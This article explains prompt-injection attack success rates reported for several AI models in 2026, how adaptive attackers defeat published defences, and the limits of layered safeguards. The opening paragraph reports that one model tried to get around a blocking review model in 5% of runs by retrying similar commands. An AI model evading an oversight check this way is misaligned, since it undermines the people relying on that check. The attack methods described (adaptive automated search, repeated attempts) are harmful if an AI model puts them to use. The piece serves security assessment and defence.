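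Some products let a second model approve actions instead of the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Auto-review feature uses another model to judge certain risky commands and can block them. This avoids tiring the user with approval requests, but the first model may try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's test, Astra never did this, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar.

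### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers now publish how often injected instructions succeed against their models, but the figures depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets and who wrote the attacks:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
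| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Anthropic's test, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

OpenAI's own test shows the largest improvement. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against its earlier model and 0.21% of the time against Astra, a drop by a factor of 18. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to run this test, so Astra had already been trained on the same kind of attack.

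Astra's improvement was smaller on attacks from outside the company. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems, supplied 1,810 attacks from its contests in the first half of 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. These attacks predate Astra's release, so replaying them doesn't show what attackers could do by adapting to its defences.

Other OpenAI models may be less resistant than Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the Astra family. If OpenAI measured both in the same way, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra.

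Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are better still. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The Gray Swan results don't prove that Opus 5 is four times as secure as Astra, because each company published its own results and may have used different attacks and settings.

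In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate of attacks depended heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Anthropic's attacker could adapt between attempts, and by the 200th it had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

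Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in about a fifth of the cases. With safeguards, it did so in more cases, but at least one attempt still succeeded in more than half.

The security company PromptArmor tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says its attacks work on leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The company wants to show that its attacks are strong, but the second claim also suggests that Google's model resists most published attacks.

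Low attack success rates in a developer's tests haven't stopped researchers from finding new attacks. Anthropic reported a 1% attack success rate for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The attacker in its tests tried and combined many techniques known to work. This is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't include techniques nobody has thought of yet. Later, in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Claude for Chrome was among the targets, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026).

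### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can do well against old attacks but fail against one designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its rules). The defences included marking, special training and classifiers, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

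The researchers adapted their attacks with automated search, keeping what worked and revising what didn't. Success rates rose above 90% against most of the defences. People in an online contest did even better than the automated methods. The developers had mostly tested their defences against attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

Developers can fairly reply that these attackers could make many attempts and see the results, while someone who plants text on a web page may get one chance per visitor and never learn why it failed. A company can also detect and block an account that sends thousands of test attacks. These arguments are weaker when the model is open, or when an attacker can buy the product and test it in private.

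Companies combine several defences. OpenAI describes its address check as one layer among several, along with training, monitoring and continued attacks by its own testers. If one layer stopped 90% of attacks and a second independently stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through both. But layers often fail together, so more attacks can get through. A sentence that looks like part of the user's task may fool the classifier and the model for the same reason, and an attacker who can test the whole system will look for such a sentence.

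Training against an adaptive attacker, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, addresses the criticism more directly. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks suggests that some of the resistance carries over to attacks by people. But OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

CaMeL was not among the 12 defences, and clever wording is much less useful against systems like it. An attacker who completely fools the reading model still can't add a line to the program. They would have to find a policy that allows too much, an indirect leak, or a false answer that is harmful by itself.
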